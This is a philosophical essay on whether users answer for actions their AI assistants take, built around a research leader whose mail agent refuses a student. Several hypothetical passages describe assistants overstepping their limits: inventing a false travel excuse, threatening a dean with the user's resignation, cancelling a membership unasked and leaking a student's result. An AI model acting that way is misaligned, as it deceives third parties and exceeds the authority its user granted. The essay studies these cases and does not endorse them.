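# Keeping users answerable for what they do through AI assistants

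## What it means to answer for an action

For some years, most AI assistants produced text and left their users to act on it. Current assistants also send messages, book rooms, buy tickets and decline invitations for their users, who often see none of the steps. These actions affect other people, some of whom will want an explanation. Whether the user owes them one, and what sort, is a question about answerability. A person is answerable for an action when others can justifiably demand that person's reasons for it.

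Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe a "secretary agent" in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. The leader of a research group has an AI assistant manage her professional mail, which comes from collaborators, journalists, administrative staff and students. The assistant handles dozens of items an hour. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines low-priority requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. Suppose a student asks for half an hour to discuss a thesis chapter, and the assistant sends a polite refusal in the leader's name. She never saw the request. A few days later, the student asks her why she said no.

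### Assistants that act

Baum and colleagues separate systems that answer from systems that act. Answering here means supplying text on request, not answering *for* something. A chatbot that drafts a refusal only answers, because the leader reads the draft, perhaps softens a line, and decides whether to send it, whereas the secretary agent sends the refusal itself. People call such an assistant an agent because it plans and takes several steps by itself.

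She may have told the assistant to refuse all student meetings until after a grant deadline, told it only to keep her mornings free, or switched it on without ever mentioning students. In each case the refusal is a delegated action, meaning something the assistant did for her, though her part in it gets smaller from the first case to the last.

Baum and colleagues borrow the management writer Peter Drucker's picture of a manager who sets goals and limits beforehand, stays out of the way during the work, and assesses the results afterwards. This works with a human secretary partly because he learns over months what matters to the office, and because the manager can ask him whether he understands why, for example, student meetings matter. Baum and colleagues think she can't rely on either with an AI agent. She has to tell the assistant explicitly what she cares about, and she can't count on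 it to fill in anything she leaves out.

One obvious remedy is the approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse a step before the assistant takes it. This lets the user make the final decision. But for a leader whose assistant handles dozens of emails an hour, properly considering every prompt would be almost as much work as handling the mail herself.

### Reasons, and who may ask for them

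In his Tanner Lectures *The Significance of Choice*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains that people are answerable for their decisions and intentions because these rest on reasons, or at least on something they took for reasons. It can therefore be quite proper to ask someone, "Why do you think you can treat me this way?" But it makes no sense to ask accusingly, "Why are you so tall?", because people have no reasons for their height.

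Angela Smith (2012) makes this idea more exact in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*. To be morally responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to demands to justify it, even if nobody is in a position to make them. The person need not have thought her reasons through at the time or remember them now, as long as she had them and others can reasonably expect her to defend them. Smith's account therefore covers much that people never consciously decide, including what they tend to notice and many of their unintentional omissions, because these usually reflect what they think matters. If the leader gave the assistant no instruction about students because she didn't think of them, the student can ask about that too.

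Maximilian Kiener's 2024 article *AI and Responsibility* distinguishes answering for an action from giving a causal explanation of it. A leader who says "The software gave your message a low score" is reporting what happened, as an eyewitness might. Her report may be true, but it leaves out her reasons for running her office this way. An answer can be short and needs no technical detail. Kiener's example is a lorry driver who, through sheer bad luck, runs over a child, and who can say little more than that he took every care and that what happened was beyond his control. Users of AI can therefore answer for what they do even though most can't reconstruct how an assistant ranked one message against another. That inability also doesn't excuse them from answering. As Baum and colleagues point out, the student is still owed an answer when the leader can't work out which considerations the assistant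 weighed.

The student has standing to ask because the leader's role includes looking after her students' supervision. A collaborator whose confidential draft the assistant forwarded would also have standing, but a stranger curious about her calendar would not. *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, a chapter on answerability in morals and in law, stresses that whoever holds a person answerable must also be ready to listen to the answer.

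### Character, blame and the law

The word "responsibility" covers several related ideas that are easy to confuse. David Shoemaker, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability: Toward a Wider Theory of Moral Responsibility* (2011), argued that everyday moral practice contains three distinct conceptions of it. A review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews distinguishes them by what each evaluates: attributability concerns a person's character, answerability her judgment, and accountability her regard for others. A student who decides that the leader is a cold person is making a judgment of attributability. If the student asks the leader for her reasons, he is treating her as answerable. If he resents her, tells the rest of the group and files a complaint, he is holding her accountable, which for Shoemaker exposes her to sanctions,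 starting with an angry look.

Smith's article is a reply to Shoemaker. She thinks answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Shoemaker describes a husband, George, who ignores his wife's hints every year and gives her carnations, the flowers she likes least. She is quietly disappointed. In a second story, she discovers that George has been having affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker finds a different kind of responsibility in each story. Smith thinks both involve the same kind, though George's failing is much worse in the second. She adds that if the wife one day lost her temper over the carnations, nothing about George would have changed. Smith's reading of this example seems more convincing. The disagreement matters little for the leader and her student, since on either view a person can owe someone her reasons before anybody has settled whether she deserves blame.

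Blameworthiness goes beyond answerability, because a blameworthy person is a fitting target of blame, with no justification or excuse available. Smith and Shoemaker do agree that answerability depends on the person's own judgment, which matters a great deal for assistants. Kiener drops this requirement in what he calls strict moral answerability, under which a person can owe an account of a harm without being at fault for it.

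Liability is a duty, usually a legal one, to compensate someone or bear a penalty, and it can exist where nobody deserves blame. Suppose the assistant forwards an unpublished manuscript, and the leader has signed a contract under which she pays for any disclosure, whatever the cause. She owes the money however careful she was. Kiener distinguishes his view from the legal doctrine of strict liability for this reason. Under strict liability, evidence of due care does not change the outcome, whereas a person who is strictly answerable can still avert blame by showing that she took care. Ewing, writing on the law of civil wrongs, makes a related distinction, taken from Scanlon, between what a person may rightly be judged for and what she owes to other people, which includes paying damages.

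### What the leader can say

The leader in the corridor can honestly reply in several ways, which concede different things. Baum and colleagues discuss these replies for a case in which refusals to students accumulate over a week, but the replies apply equally well to a single refusal.

She can justify the refusal by telling the student why it was right. A grant application was due that afternoon, the chapter could wait until Monday, and she would have put the application first herself. She admits no fault in saying this.

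She can excuse the refusal, which means admitting that it was wrong but denying that she is to blame. She says it was wrong because thesis supervision should never count as routine mail. But the company that provides the assistant had changed the way it sorts messages the night before, without telling anyone, and she had no reasonable way of finding out.

She can also deny that the assistant's action caused the harm, for example because the assistant offered the student a time on Thursday and the department's booking system cancelled the slot. The student should then take the question elsewhere. Baum and colleagues also allow for exemption, where the harm falls outside anything her role required her to guard against. This might apply if the request had come from a student at another university whom she has never agreed to supervise. If none of these replies is true, she is left to admit the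 failing and apologise.

She will probably think first of replying, "I never saw your message." On its own, this is none of the above, but it may become an excuse, depending on why she never saw it.

### Control and knowledge

*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes two conditions that philosophers usually say a person must meet to be open to praise or blame for an action. She must have had an adequate degree of control over the action (the control condition) and been suitably aware of what she was doing (the knowledge condition).

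Some take control to mean that the leader could have done otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give the most influential account of a rival view. They ask whether the process that led to the behaviour was the person's own and whether it responds to reasons, so that a good enough reason against acting could have changed the result. The leader's decision to switch the assistant on easily passes this test. The refusal came from a process inside the assistant, and it is much less clear that this process was hers, however well it responds to reasons.

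To have the required knowledge, she must be aware of her action under a fitting description, of its moral significance and of its likely consequences. Some philosophers add that she must believe she had an alternative. Delegation causes trouble with the description. The leader knew that she was letting software handle her mail, but not that she was turning away a student who was stuck on a chapter.

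The encyclopedia's entry on the knowledge condition gives an example that also applies here. John presses a button on a gym wall, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she breaks an arm. John's ignorance seems to excuse him unless he threw away the instruction booklet without reading it or walked past a warning sign above the button. Most philosophers hold that ignorance does not fully excuse a person who is to blame for it. The leader might likewise be to blame for her ignorance if she clicked past a setup page listing the kinds of message the assistant would decline, or never opened a weekly log.

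Some philosophers, Michael Zimmerman among them, think this line of reasoning would make blame far rarer than people suppose, with or without AI. If blame requires awareness, then she is to blame for skipping the setup page only if she knew, when she skipped it, what she was risking. People rarely know that when they skip a page, so we have to look for an earlier knowing lapse, and then a still earlier one, and often there is none. Their opponents reply that a person can be aware of something without thinking about it at the time. A babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and serves the wrong food, for example, seems blameworthy. That seems closer to how most people would judge a leader who knew, even if she wasn't thinking about it, that students write to her at short notice.

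### Persons and preferences

Some philosophers think that answering for one's conduct is closely connected with being a person. Scanlon holds that moral criticism applies only to beings with a capacity for "critically reflective, rational self-governance." Such beings can judge what they did and the thinking behind it, and that judgment affects what they do next. He compares this with Harry Frankfurt's distinction between persons and "wantons", creatures that have desires but don't care which of them they act on. When the leader regards a past decision as hers, she can ask herself why she made it and whether she still accepts the reasons. The alternative is what P. F. Strawson, whom Scanlon discusses, called the objective attitude, in which one sees a human being as something to manage, cure or train. If everyone stopped asking the leader for reasons on the grounds that she only runs the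 software, they would move a little towards seeing her that way. Being answered matters to the student too, because, as Kiener argues, to answer someone is to respect her as a person who can make claims of her own.

A designer might set all this aside and build an assistant that simply gives users what they prefer, and there are good reasons to do so. The economist John Harsanyi, in an essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and Beyond*, held that a person's own preferences, once corrected for factual error and careless thinking, settle what is good for her. People disagree deeply about how to live, and a system that follows their preferences does not have to pick a side. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) criticises the preference view but grants that this restraint protects pluralism. The alternatives also have difficulties. *Positive Alignment* (2026),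 which favours AI that supports human flourishing, raises but does not settle the question of who would have the standing to define flourishing or to resist a user's stated wishes in its name. The preference view can also make room for the value of choosing. If the leader would rather deal with her students herself, that is one more preference, and a good assistant will respect it.

Scanlon agrees with part of this. One reason to order for yourself in a restaurant is that you are likely to get what you want, so when the food is unfamiliar you may do better to let a more experienced friend order. But he wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would choose better, because his choice shows something about what he feels and remembers. The preference view can explain this by counting his wish to choose among his preferences. The student's case is harder to explain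 this way. If an assistant predicts the leader perfectly and declines exactly the meetings she would have wanted to decline, she gets what she prefers without deciding anything about this student. Her liking the outcome gives the student no reason for the refusal. She could look at the request now and stand by the refusal or take it back, but then she would be making the decision late.

The assistant may also change her preferences. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* warns that an AI delegate can serve a person's stated objective while gradually reducing her ability to revise it. After a year, a leader who never sees the requests may have stopped thinking about supervision and come to like her empty afternoons. The assistant would then be satisfying a preference it helped create.

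The leader may still have something to answer for even if she made no decision. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon distinguishes having a choice from making one. Someone who clicks "Agree" on software terms that include a clause giving away half his money had the choice not to agree, but he never chose to give the money away. Sometimes, though, having the choice is what matters. Scanlon thinks a climber who signs a gym's waiver may give up his right to complain about injuries without being aware that he is doing so. The leader could have opened the log and overruled the assistant on any day of the week, so the student may fairly ask her why she didn't.

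## Whether users are the authors of what their assistants do

The leader knew that she was handing over her mail, but not that she was turning away a student. From that difference one can build an argument that she is not the author of the refusal at all:

1. A person authors an action only under a description that she intends or knowingly accepts.
2. A user who sets only a goal neither intends nor knows the means.
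3. So she does not author the means.

The phrase "under a description" goes back to the philosophers G. E. M. Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who pointed out that a single action fits many descriptions and a person may intend it under only some of them. Oedipus meant to marry Jocasta but did not mean to marry his mother, although Jocasta was his mother. The leader told her assistant to keep her mornings free, and she authored that instruction whatever happens next. Under this argument, the only thing she did not author is the means, here the refusal.

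Valente (2026) gives a similar example in *The Interposition Problem*, a contribution to a European Commission online forum. A user tells an assistant to handle her inbox for the week. One message looks urgent, and the assistant replies, committing her to a meeting, a payment or a public position. Valente concludes that the user authorised the decision without authoring it.

### Side effects and carelessness

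Premise 1 includes the words "knowingly accepts" to cover side effects. Suppose the leader blocks all meetings until her grant deadline, knowing that this will make some students hand in their chapters late. Their lateness does not help her application, and she would rather avoid it, but she goes ahead. Under Premise 1 the delay is her doing, which seems right, since a student who had missed his due date would not be satisfied to hear that she only wanted to finish the application.

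Negligence is harder to account for. A driver glances at his phone and knocks down a cyclist. He didn't intend or accept this, and the possibility may never have crossed his mind, yet anyone would say that he knocked her down. If that counts as authorship, premise 1 is false.

A defender can reply that authorship means something narrower. The driver caused the fall and is to blame for looking at his phone, but he authored only the glance. This saves the premise, but not being the author then no longer excuses anyone. A user who learns that she didn't author a refusal has learned very little about whether she may be blamed for it. The narrow sense is still probably the better one to keep, because the cyclist would feel quite differently about a driver who had aimed at her, and it is useful to have a word for that difference.

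### Endorsing the means in advance

As stated, premise 2 proves too much. People sign their names without knowing which muscles they are using, and a passenger who asks a taxi driver for the station may not know the route. She intends to get there by some sensible route, and that intention covers whichever one the driver takes. Her ignorance starts to matter when the means is itself open to question, for example if the driver drives on the pavement.

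With AI agents, much depends on what the general intention covers. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents fails, observes that these systems work from vague instructions in ordinary language, so users hand over not only the task but also considerable authority over how to do it.

A user can deliberately extend her intention to cover what her assistant does. Baum and colleagues propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the assistant starts. It sets out her purposes, what the assistant may do without asking, which considerations it should weigh, and when it should refer a matter to her. Suppose the leader's agenda allows the assistant, before a deadline, to refuse any meeting that can wait a week, including meetings with students. When the assistant refuses one, it applies a rule that she laid down, so Premise 2 is false of a user like her. A standing order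 at a bank works in much the same way. The account holder pays her rent on the first of the month, even if she is asleep at the time.

However, Baum and colleagues discuss cases in which the assistant has to choose between considerations that the agenda left unranked. When the leader reads the log afterwards, she may discover that she already had a ranking but never wrote it down. If the assistant's choice matches it, she can perhaps say that she had already accepted the means. Or she may discover that she has no settled view about whether supervision comes before press enquiries, in which case the assistant was not carrying out a decision of hers.

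Vague instructions don't always reduce the user's responsibility. Someone who says "whatever it takes" and then doesn't check what the assistant does has accepted quite a lot, including means she would be embarrassed to name. In experiments, people who could set an AI a goal cheated more than people who had to write out its rules. The argument against authorship therefore applies to fewer cases than it first appears to. It works for means that the user's instructions didn't cover, even in general terms, and that she had no reason to expect.

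### Instrument, proxy, partner or agent

The user's position depends on what the assistant is, which the argument so far has not covered. The assistant may be an instrument, a proxy, a partner in a joint action or an agent in its own right.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe how machines are usually treated as instruments. A driver is responsible for what a car does when it works as specified, but responsibility may pass to the manufacturer if the brakes fail because they were badly fitted at the factory. Two later papers argue for keeping AI in this category. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that artificial systems cannot bear normative standing, because people assess what the systems produce and the systems take no part in the assessment. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that systems built on optimisation cannot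 respond to norms. It concludes that people can't hand over normative judgment to them, and that those who use AI face "intensely concentrated accountability."

On this model, the refusal is the leader's own act, just as a letter she typed herself would be. But the word "specified" is hard to apply to an assistant. Brakes have a specification, while the instruction "handle my mail" doesn't settle whether an assistant that turns away a student is working or malfunctioning.

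An assistant also supplies part of the deliberation, since it ranks the student's request against the journalist's. Ranking alone doesn't stop it from being an instrument. A spam filter also ranks messages, by weights its owner never sees, and people still regard it as a tool. But the owner has no wish to judge spam herself, whereas judging what half an hour with a student is worth is part of the leader's job. Defenders of the instrument model can reply that the assistant only computed a score and made no judgment. In that case, nobody judged the refusal before it went out, and they are attributing it to the leader because there is no other candidate. That may justify making her answer for the refusal, but it is weak grounds for calling her its author.

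Some developers want assistants to do more of the thinking. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory, where it means the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without examining them. For current AI systems, they write, this zone covers any request that doesn't trigger a safety filter. They want assistants to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context and ask about it. Such an assistant is less of an instrument, but its questions give the user a chance to do some of the deliberating herself.

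The proxy model rests on the legal maxim *qui facit per alium facit per se*, which holds that whoever acts through another acts himself. In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes called the representative an "actor" and the person represented the "author", who owns whatever the actor does within the authority given. *Delegation Rights* (2026) applies the idea to online accounts. It defines an account holder's right to let software use the entitlements she already has. She can revoke the permission, the software can do nothing that she couldn't do herself, and she remains the party to the contract. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that users should ordinarily be entitled to reach online services through such agents, provided the agents disclose whom they act for.

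So the user is the author only of what her assistant does within the authority she gave it. Users seem to think along these lines. The study *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) found that students using a general-purpose agent objected to actions they hadn't authorised rather than to incorrect output.

It is often unclear where the assistant's authority ends. The survey *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) lists this among the difficulties that the legal scholar Noam Kolt finds in applying agency law to AI. The maxim is also a rule about whose act something counts as. That is useful when software has agreed to a contract and the other side wants to be paid, but counting an act as the user's doesn't show that she intended it.

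The philosopher Eric Wiland argues that one person can be responsible for what another does if the two act together and the second takes direction from the first. A leader does something a little like this when she and her assistant pass a draft back and forth. She changes a line, the assistant rewrites the paragraph around it, and she ends up as co-author of a letter that neither would have produced alone. But philosophers usually require each party to intend that they act together, and it's doubtful that an assistant intends this. The account also applies only when the user takes part, so it doesn't cover a leader whose assistant answers mail she hasn't opened.

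If the assistant is an agent, its actions are its own and the user is at most the person who started it. Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can separate and assign where doing so solves a problem, and they think it unhelpful to ask whether an AI really is a person. Maritime law, for example, lets a court arrest and sell a ship when its owners are out of reach, and nobody has to believe the ship is conscious. A court could similarly seize an assistant's funds. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* describes a related proposal for "law-following" AIs, which would have legal duties without being legal persons.

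Leibo and colleagues mainly have ownerless systems in mind, such as one that keeps earning its own server costs after its owner has died. Where there is a user, she becomes something like an owner, who may alter or delete the assistant, or a guardian, who looks after its affairs. The leader might be comfortable with this, but the student has less reason to be. As Leibo and colleagues warn, an owner can keep the benefits of an AI and then claim that she neither controlled nor foresaw the decision that caused the damage.

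### Whether an assistant breaks the chain

A user who regards her assistant as an agent might also appeal to an old rule about intermediaries. In *Causation in the Law*, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a second person's free, informed and deliberate act normally breaks the causal connection between what the first person did and the harm. Suppose a head of department truthfully tells a spiteful reviewer that a rival once rejected one of his papers, and the reviewer then savages the rival's grant application. Under this rule, the harm is the reviewer's doing.

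The rule fits assistants badly because it was made for adults of sound mind who know what they are doing and act under no pressure. The reviewer had a grudge of his own and could have let it go, whereas the assistant was screening mail because the leader had told it to. Even between people, giving an order is different from passing on information. If the head of department had ordered a junior colleague to write the damning review, few would say that the colleague's compliance excused the head.

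There is also a good case that the rule fails in morals even for free adults. The head of department wanted the application to fail, knew the reviewer, and chose his words to suit him. If he had forged the review himself, he would still have relied on things beyond his control, such as the panel reading it. Davidson wrote that people never do more than move their bodies and that "the rest is up to nature." If the head can be fully responsible for the results of a forged review, it's hard to see why he should be less responsible for what the reviewer does, since he intended and foresaw both. The reviewer is also to blame, but that doesn't have to reduce the head's blame.

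One reply is that a result is fragile when it depends on another person's free choice. The reviewer might have been in a good mood that day, or might have read the application and liked it, so the head had less control over the reviewer than over his own pen. This is true, but when an unreliable plan works as intended, the result is still the planner's doing. Fragility seems to matter mostly because it makes results harder to foresee.

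A user's responsibility therefore depends less on whether the assistant is free than on what the user could foresee. A leader who knows that her assistant regularly turns students away, and leaves it running because that suits her, can't avoid responsibility by blaming it, whatever kind of thing it is. A leader who neither wanted nor expected the refusals has a better excuse, but that excuse would be just as good if the assistant were only a tool.

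### From a dictated letter to an unasked act

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish requests by how finely they specify the objective and how much autonomy they leave. Varying both together gives a scale that runs from a dictated letter to an assistant that acts without any request.

| What the user says | Instrument | Proxy | Partner | Agent in its own right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dictated letter | Author | Author | Sole author | Author |
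| "Decline politely" | Author | Author, if the wording stays within her authority | Co-author | Author of the refusal, not of the wording |
| "Handle my mail" | Author | Author of routine replies | Co-author while she keeps taking part | Not the author |
| "Raise my income" | Author, in so far as there is a specification | Not the author unless she grants further powers | Not the author | Not the author |
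| Nothing: the assistant acts on a predicted preference | Not the author | Author only under a standing delegation | Not the author | Not the author |

Nobody disputes the dictated letter, since even a human typist doesn't become its author.

When the leader tells her assistant to "decline politely", she has decided to refuse, so the refusal is hers on every model. But suppose the assistant falsely writes that she will be travelling that week. Polite refusals often contain a small untruth. She has accepted the lie if she knows that her assistant makes up excuses and lets it continue. If the lie surprises her, she hasn't accepted it, and a defender of the proxy model can say that "politely" gave no authority to lie. Under the instrument model, the lie is hers in either case, which seems harsh.

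When a leader tells her AI assistant to "handle my mail", the assistant decides whom to refuse and how. A human secretary given the same instruction could rightly tell a colleague, "I turned him down." Under the proxy model, the assistant's routine replies still count as the leader's, but a message that commits her to a year's collaboration does not.

Suppose a user tells her assistant "Raise my income", which names a result but grants no particular powers. A human agent given only those words would come back with questions. The assistant instead writes to the dean that she will resign unless her salary goes up. The partner model doesn't cover her case, because she left the assistant to choose how to reach the result. The instrument model still makes the letter hers, though she specified almost nothing about it. Valente would forbid such a letter whatever the user had consented to. He argues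 that nobody should delegate actions that both can't be undone and express who the person is, such as ending an important professional relationship. Even someone who rejects this ban can see a problem with the letter, since a threat to resign expresses an intention that the user hasn't formed.

At the top of the ladder, the assistant notices that the leader hasn't opened a learned society's newsletter for two years, and it cancels her membership. *Artificial Id* (2026) describes persistent agents that choose their next action as conditions change, under a purpose the user has delegated to them. According to the paper, the fact that an agent holds her password isn't enough to show that she authorised a particular step. A record also has to connect the step to a delegation that covered it. If there was one, the cancellation can still be hers by proxy. If there wasn't, even the instrument model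 doesn't make it hers, because nobody was operating the machine.

A correct prediction doesn't make the cancellation the leader's decision, any more than it would have made the refusal hers. If she finds out about the cancellation and doesn't reverse it, her only decision is to leave it in place. Valente fears that users who do this often enough will end up approving decisions after the fact instead of making them.

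### Credit and blame

Users also care about authorship when the result is good. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue that language models affect praise and blame differently. A person deserves credit for a good result only if they made some effort or sacrifice, or showed some talent, but they can deserve blame for a bad one just by being reckless or negligent. Someone who publishes whatever a one-line request produces can easily deserve blame if the text does harm, but has done little to deserve credit if it does good. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect this to create "achievement gaps" at work, meaning useful results that no human can claim as an achievement.

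Scientific journals already expect an author both to contribute to a paper and to answer for it. An international committee of medical journal editors sets four conditions for authorship. Porsdam Mann and colleagues think a language model can arguably meet two of them, by contributing to the design or analysis and by drafting the manuscript. It cannot approve the final version in the intended sense or be accountable for the work. A researcher who leaves most of the design and drafting to a model still has to approve the final version and answer for the work.

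In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) studied how the public assigns credit and blame for writing produced with AI. Their 1,802 participants, in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore, read about Robin, who wrote a blog post unaided, with a standard language model, or with a model trained on Robin's own earlier writing. Robin then skimmed the post and published it. It contained either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved on a scale from 0 to 100.

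Participants gave Robin less credit for writing with the standard model than for writing unaided. The difference was about 19 points in the United Kingdom, 25 in the United States and 12 in China. A programming error made that comparison unusable in Singapore. In the other three countries, using the personalised model did not reduce Robin's credit by a statistically significant amount. Blame stayed about the same with AI use in the United States and China, while British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either kind of model.

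The personalised model complicates the asymmetry. Robin skimmed and published as before, but participants gave Robin credit again, and some explained that the output drew on Robin's own work. Credit therefore seems to depend on how much of the user's work went into the result, and a leader who has spent months correcting her assistant might fairly take some credit for a well-run office. Blame followed a simpler rule. As one American participant put it, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

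Blame didn't drop along with credit, as it should have if people blamed only authors. This is decent evidence that people don't treat authorship as a condition of blame. But it doesn't settle the leader's case, because Robin had at least glanced at the post and chosen to publish it. People may be more lenient towards a user whose assistant publishes without asking.

### Speechwriters, condolences and dogs

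Perhaps a user can become a message's author by adopting it, without having composed a word, just as a speech counts as a politician's even when someone else wrote it. That's plausible for Robin, and for a leader who reads a draft and presses send. But the politician knows what she is saying, and the leader can't adopt a refusal that she has never seen.

For many messages, whether the user is the author is only a question about words. A student who wants an explanation, for example, doesn't care who wrote it. But authorship matters for condolences and apologies. If an assistant notices a death in the family of a leader's colleague and sends him a warm note in her name, the note leads him to believe that she thought of him when she didn't.

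Users can have to answer for what their assistants do even when they didn't author it. This addresses a more practical worry, that users will deny authorship whenever something goes wrong. If a woman's dog gets out and bites the postman, it would be absurd to call the bite her action. She didn't want him bitten, and she may have trained the dog well and checked the gate that morning. The postman can still ask her how the dog got out and whether it has bitten anyone before, and she owes him a reply.

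The strict moral answerability that Kiener defends explains why a dog's owner is answerable when it bites someone. On this view, a person is answerable for a harm, whether or not she was at fault, if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. The owner helped cause the bite by keeping the dog, at least if a person can cause harm through what an animal does, and anyone who keeps a dog has an obligation to guard against its biting people.

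The libertarian writer Stephan Kinsella (2023), in *libertarian answer man strict liability negligence as partially intentional*, objects that owning something is a right and doesn't by itself create a duty. If his dog hurts someone, he says, it may be the other person's fault. He has a point about ownership, since a friend who minds the dog for a weekend also has to guard against bites. The duty seems to come from keeping the animal among people it could hurt. And if the postman had been teasing the dog, the owner can answer for the bite by saying so.

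Answering for what the dog did also doesn't commit its owner to accepting fault. In *Moral entanglement*, Goetze (2021) separates three things that people may do when they take responsibility for what another agent or process has caused: accept fault, assume obligations, or fulfil them. The owner can pay for the postman's stitches and mend the gate without agreeing that she did anything wrong. Goetze (2022) drew on this work on vicarious responsibility to address harms caused by autonomous systems.

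The leader is in much the same position, except that her assistant was acting on her behalf. It refused the student in her name, from her address, while doing work she had given it. She can truthfully tell him that she didn't write the message or decide to send it, but he can then ask why she had an assistant that turned students away.

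## The argument that nobody is responsible, and the replies to it

The leader might tell the student that nobody is responsible for the refusal, because neither she nor the company that built the assistant could have predicted it, and software can't be responsible for anything. Philosophers have argued about replies like this for over twenty years. They call it a responsibility gap when someone ought to be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for being responsible.

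### Matthias's argument

The term "responsibility gap" comes from *The responsibility gap* (2004), by Andreas Matthias. He begins with ordinary machines, such as a car with badly fitted brakes, where the operator or the manufacturer is responsible. He explains this by who controls the machine. The manufacturer passes control to the operator by explaining in a manual what the machine will do.

Machines that learn in use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the traffic in the building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory. It might even prove that average waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but that doesn't tell anyone what the lift will do on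 a given morning. Nor is the delay a defect in the usual sense, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it and can foresee what it will do.
2. Neither the makers nor the operators of a learning machine have enough control or foresight over some of what it does.
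3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for those actions.

Matthias says little in support of Premise 3, because his subject is the human side. The conclusion also doesn't yet establish a gap, which exists only if someone ought to have been responsible. In one of his examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, society bears the loss, and Matthias doesn't object. He then supposes that the vehicle steers itself, using what it has learned about Martian terrain, and falls into a similar hole. It isn't obvious why having nobody responsible is worse in this case. Part of his answer is that such cases will become more common, because people won't give up machines that do so much for them.

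In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons. He argued that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the people killed in it. He wrote that killing enemies when nobody can be held responsible is treating them "like vermin".

### The argument for a user

Matthias wrote about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. Many current assistants don't change their underlying network while they work for a user, though they may keep notes about her. They are still hard to predict, because their output is partly random and they respond to whatever they come across, including messages and web pages that strangers wrote. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a paper about crimes that AI agents might commit, restates the argument for such systems. It argues that the user can't be responsible because she couldn't predict how the agent would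 act, even though she prompted it. The developer couldn't predict it either, and the law doesn't treat the agent as a person. By the same reasoning, nobody is responsible for turning away the student, because the leader wrote only "handle my mail" and had no idea it would lead to that refusal.

Whether she is responsible depends largely on how precisely she had to foresee the refusal. She could easily have foreseen that an assistant with orders to decline low-priority requests would sooner or later decline one that mattered, even though she couldn't have foreseen that it would refuse this student on this day. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, report that some philosophers answer Matthias by arguing that whoever deploys a "predictably unpredictable" machine is responsible for what follows, because she could have chosen not to use it.

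The usual response is that refusing to use such machines would lose a great deal of good, especially once they make fewer mistakes than people do. That may well be true, but it shows only that the leader was right to switch the assistant on, not that the leader has nothing to answer for. A surgeon can be right to operate knowing that one patient in a hundred reacts badly, and a patient who does react badly may still ask her why she went ahead.

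### Users who took care

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, defines a gap as a case where a system's autonomy makes it unjust to blame anyone for what the system did. He describes an engineer who designs, builds and operates a self-driving vehicle by herself. She can't predict how it will behave, makes no effort to find out what could go wrong, and sends it out, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame. The vehicle's autonomy doesn't excuse her negligence, and it would excuse recklessness or malice even less.

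So a responsibility gap can open only where everyone took proper care. But people who take proper care usually aren't to blame when an ordinary machine does damage either. Königs therefore challenges those who believe in the gap to name conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but becomes blameless because the machine is autonomous.

One possible answer comes from Johannes Himmelreich, whose definition Da Silva (2024) discusses in *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate. Himmelreich compares the machine with a person instead of with another machine. On his definition, there is a gap when a very limited agent does something for which no one is responsible, although a person who did the same thing would be. Suppose the leader wrote careful instructions, tried them out and read the log every week, and the provider tested its product well. If the assistant still tells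 a journalist about a student's unpublished result, nobody is to blame, although a human secretary who did the same would be.

Königs objects that the result of this definition depends on which human secretary we imagine. A secretary fooled by a forged email into thinking the student had agreed, for example, might not be to blame. This is a fair objection to the definition, but an ordinary secretary would have no such excuse. Some gaps in blame therefore probably exist, though fewer than Matthias's argument suggests, because a user whose assistant misbehaves will often have skipped some precaution.

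Königs also doubts that such gaps would matter much. Many writers fear that if nobody is responsible, nobody will have a reason to be careful. Königs distinguishes three deterrents that people might lose: blame, a duty to pay for the damage, and punishment. But if the gap never covers careless people, they still face all three. He replies to Sparrow that there are other ways to show respect for the dead, such as building monuments or holding a minute's silence, and that if autonomous weapons would save even one life, that matters more than the message their use conveys. Königs seems right about incentives, but his reply to Sparrow is weaker because a mother can't learn from a monument why her son died.

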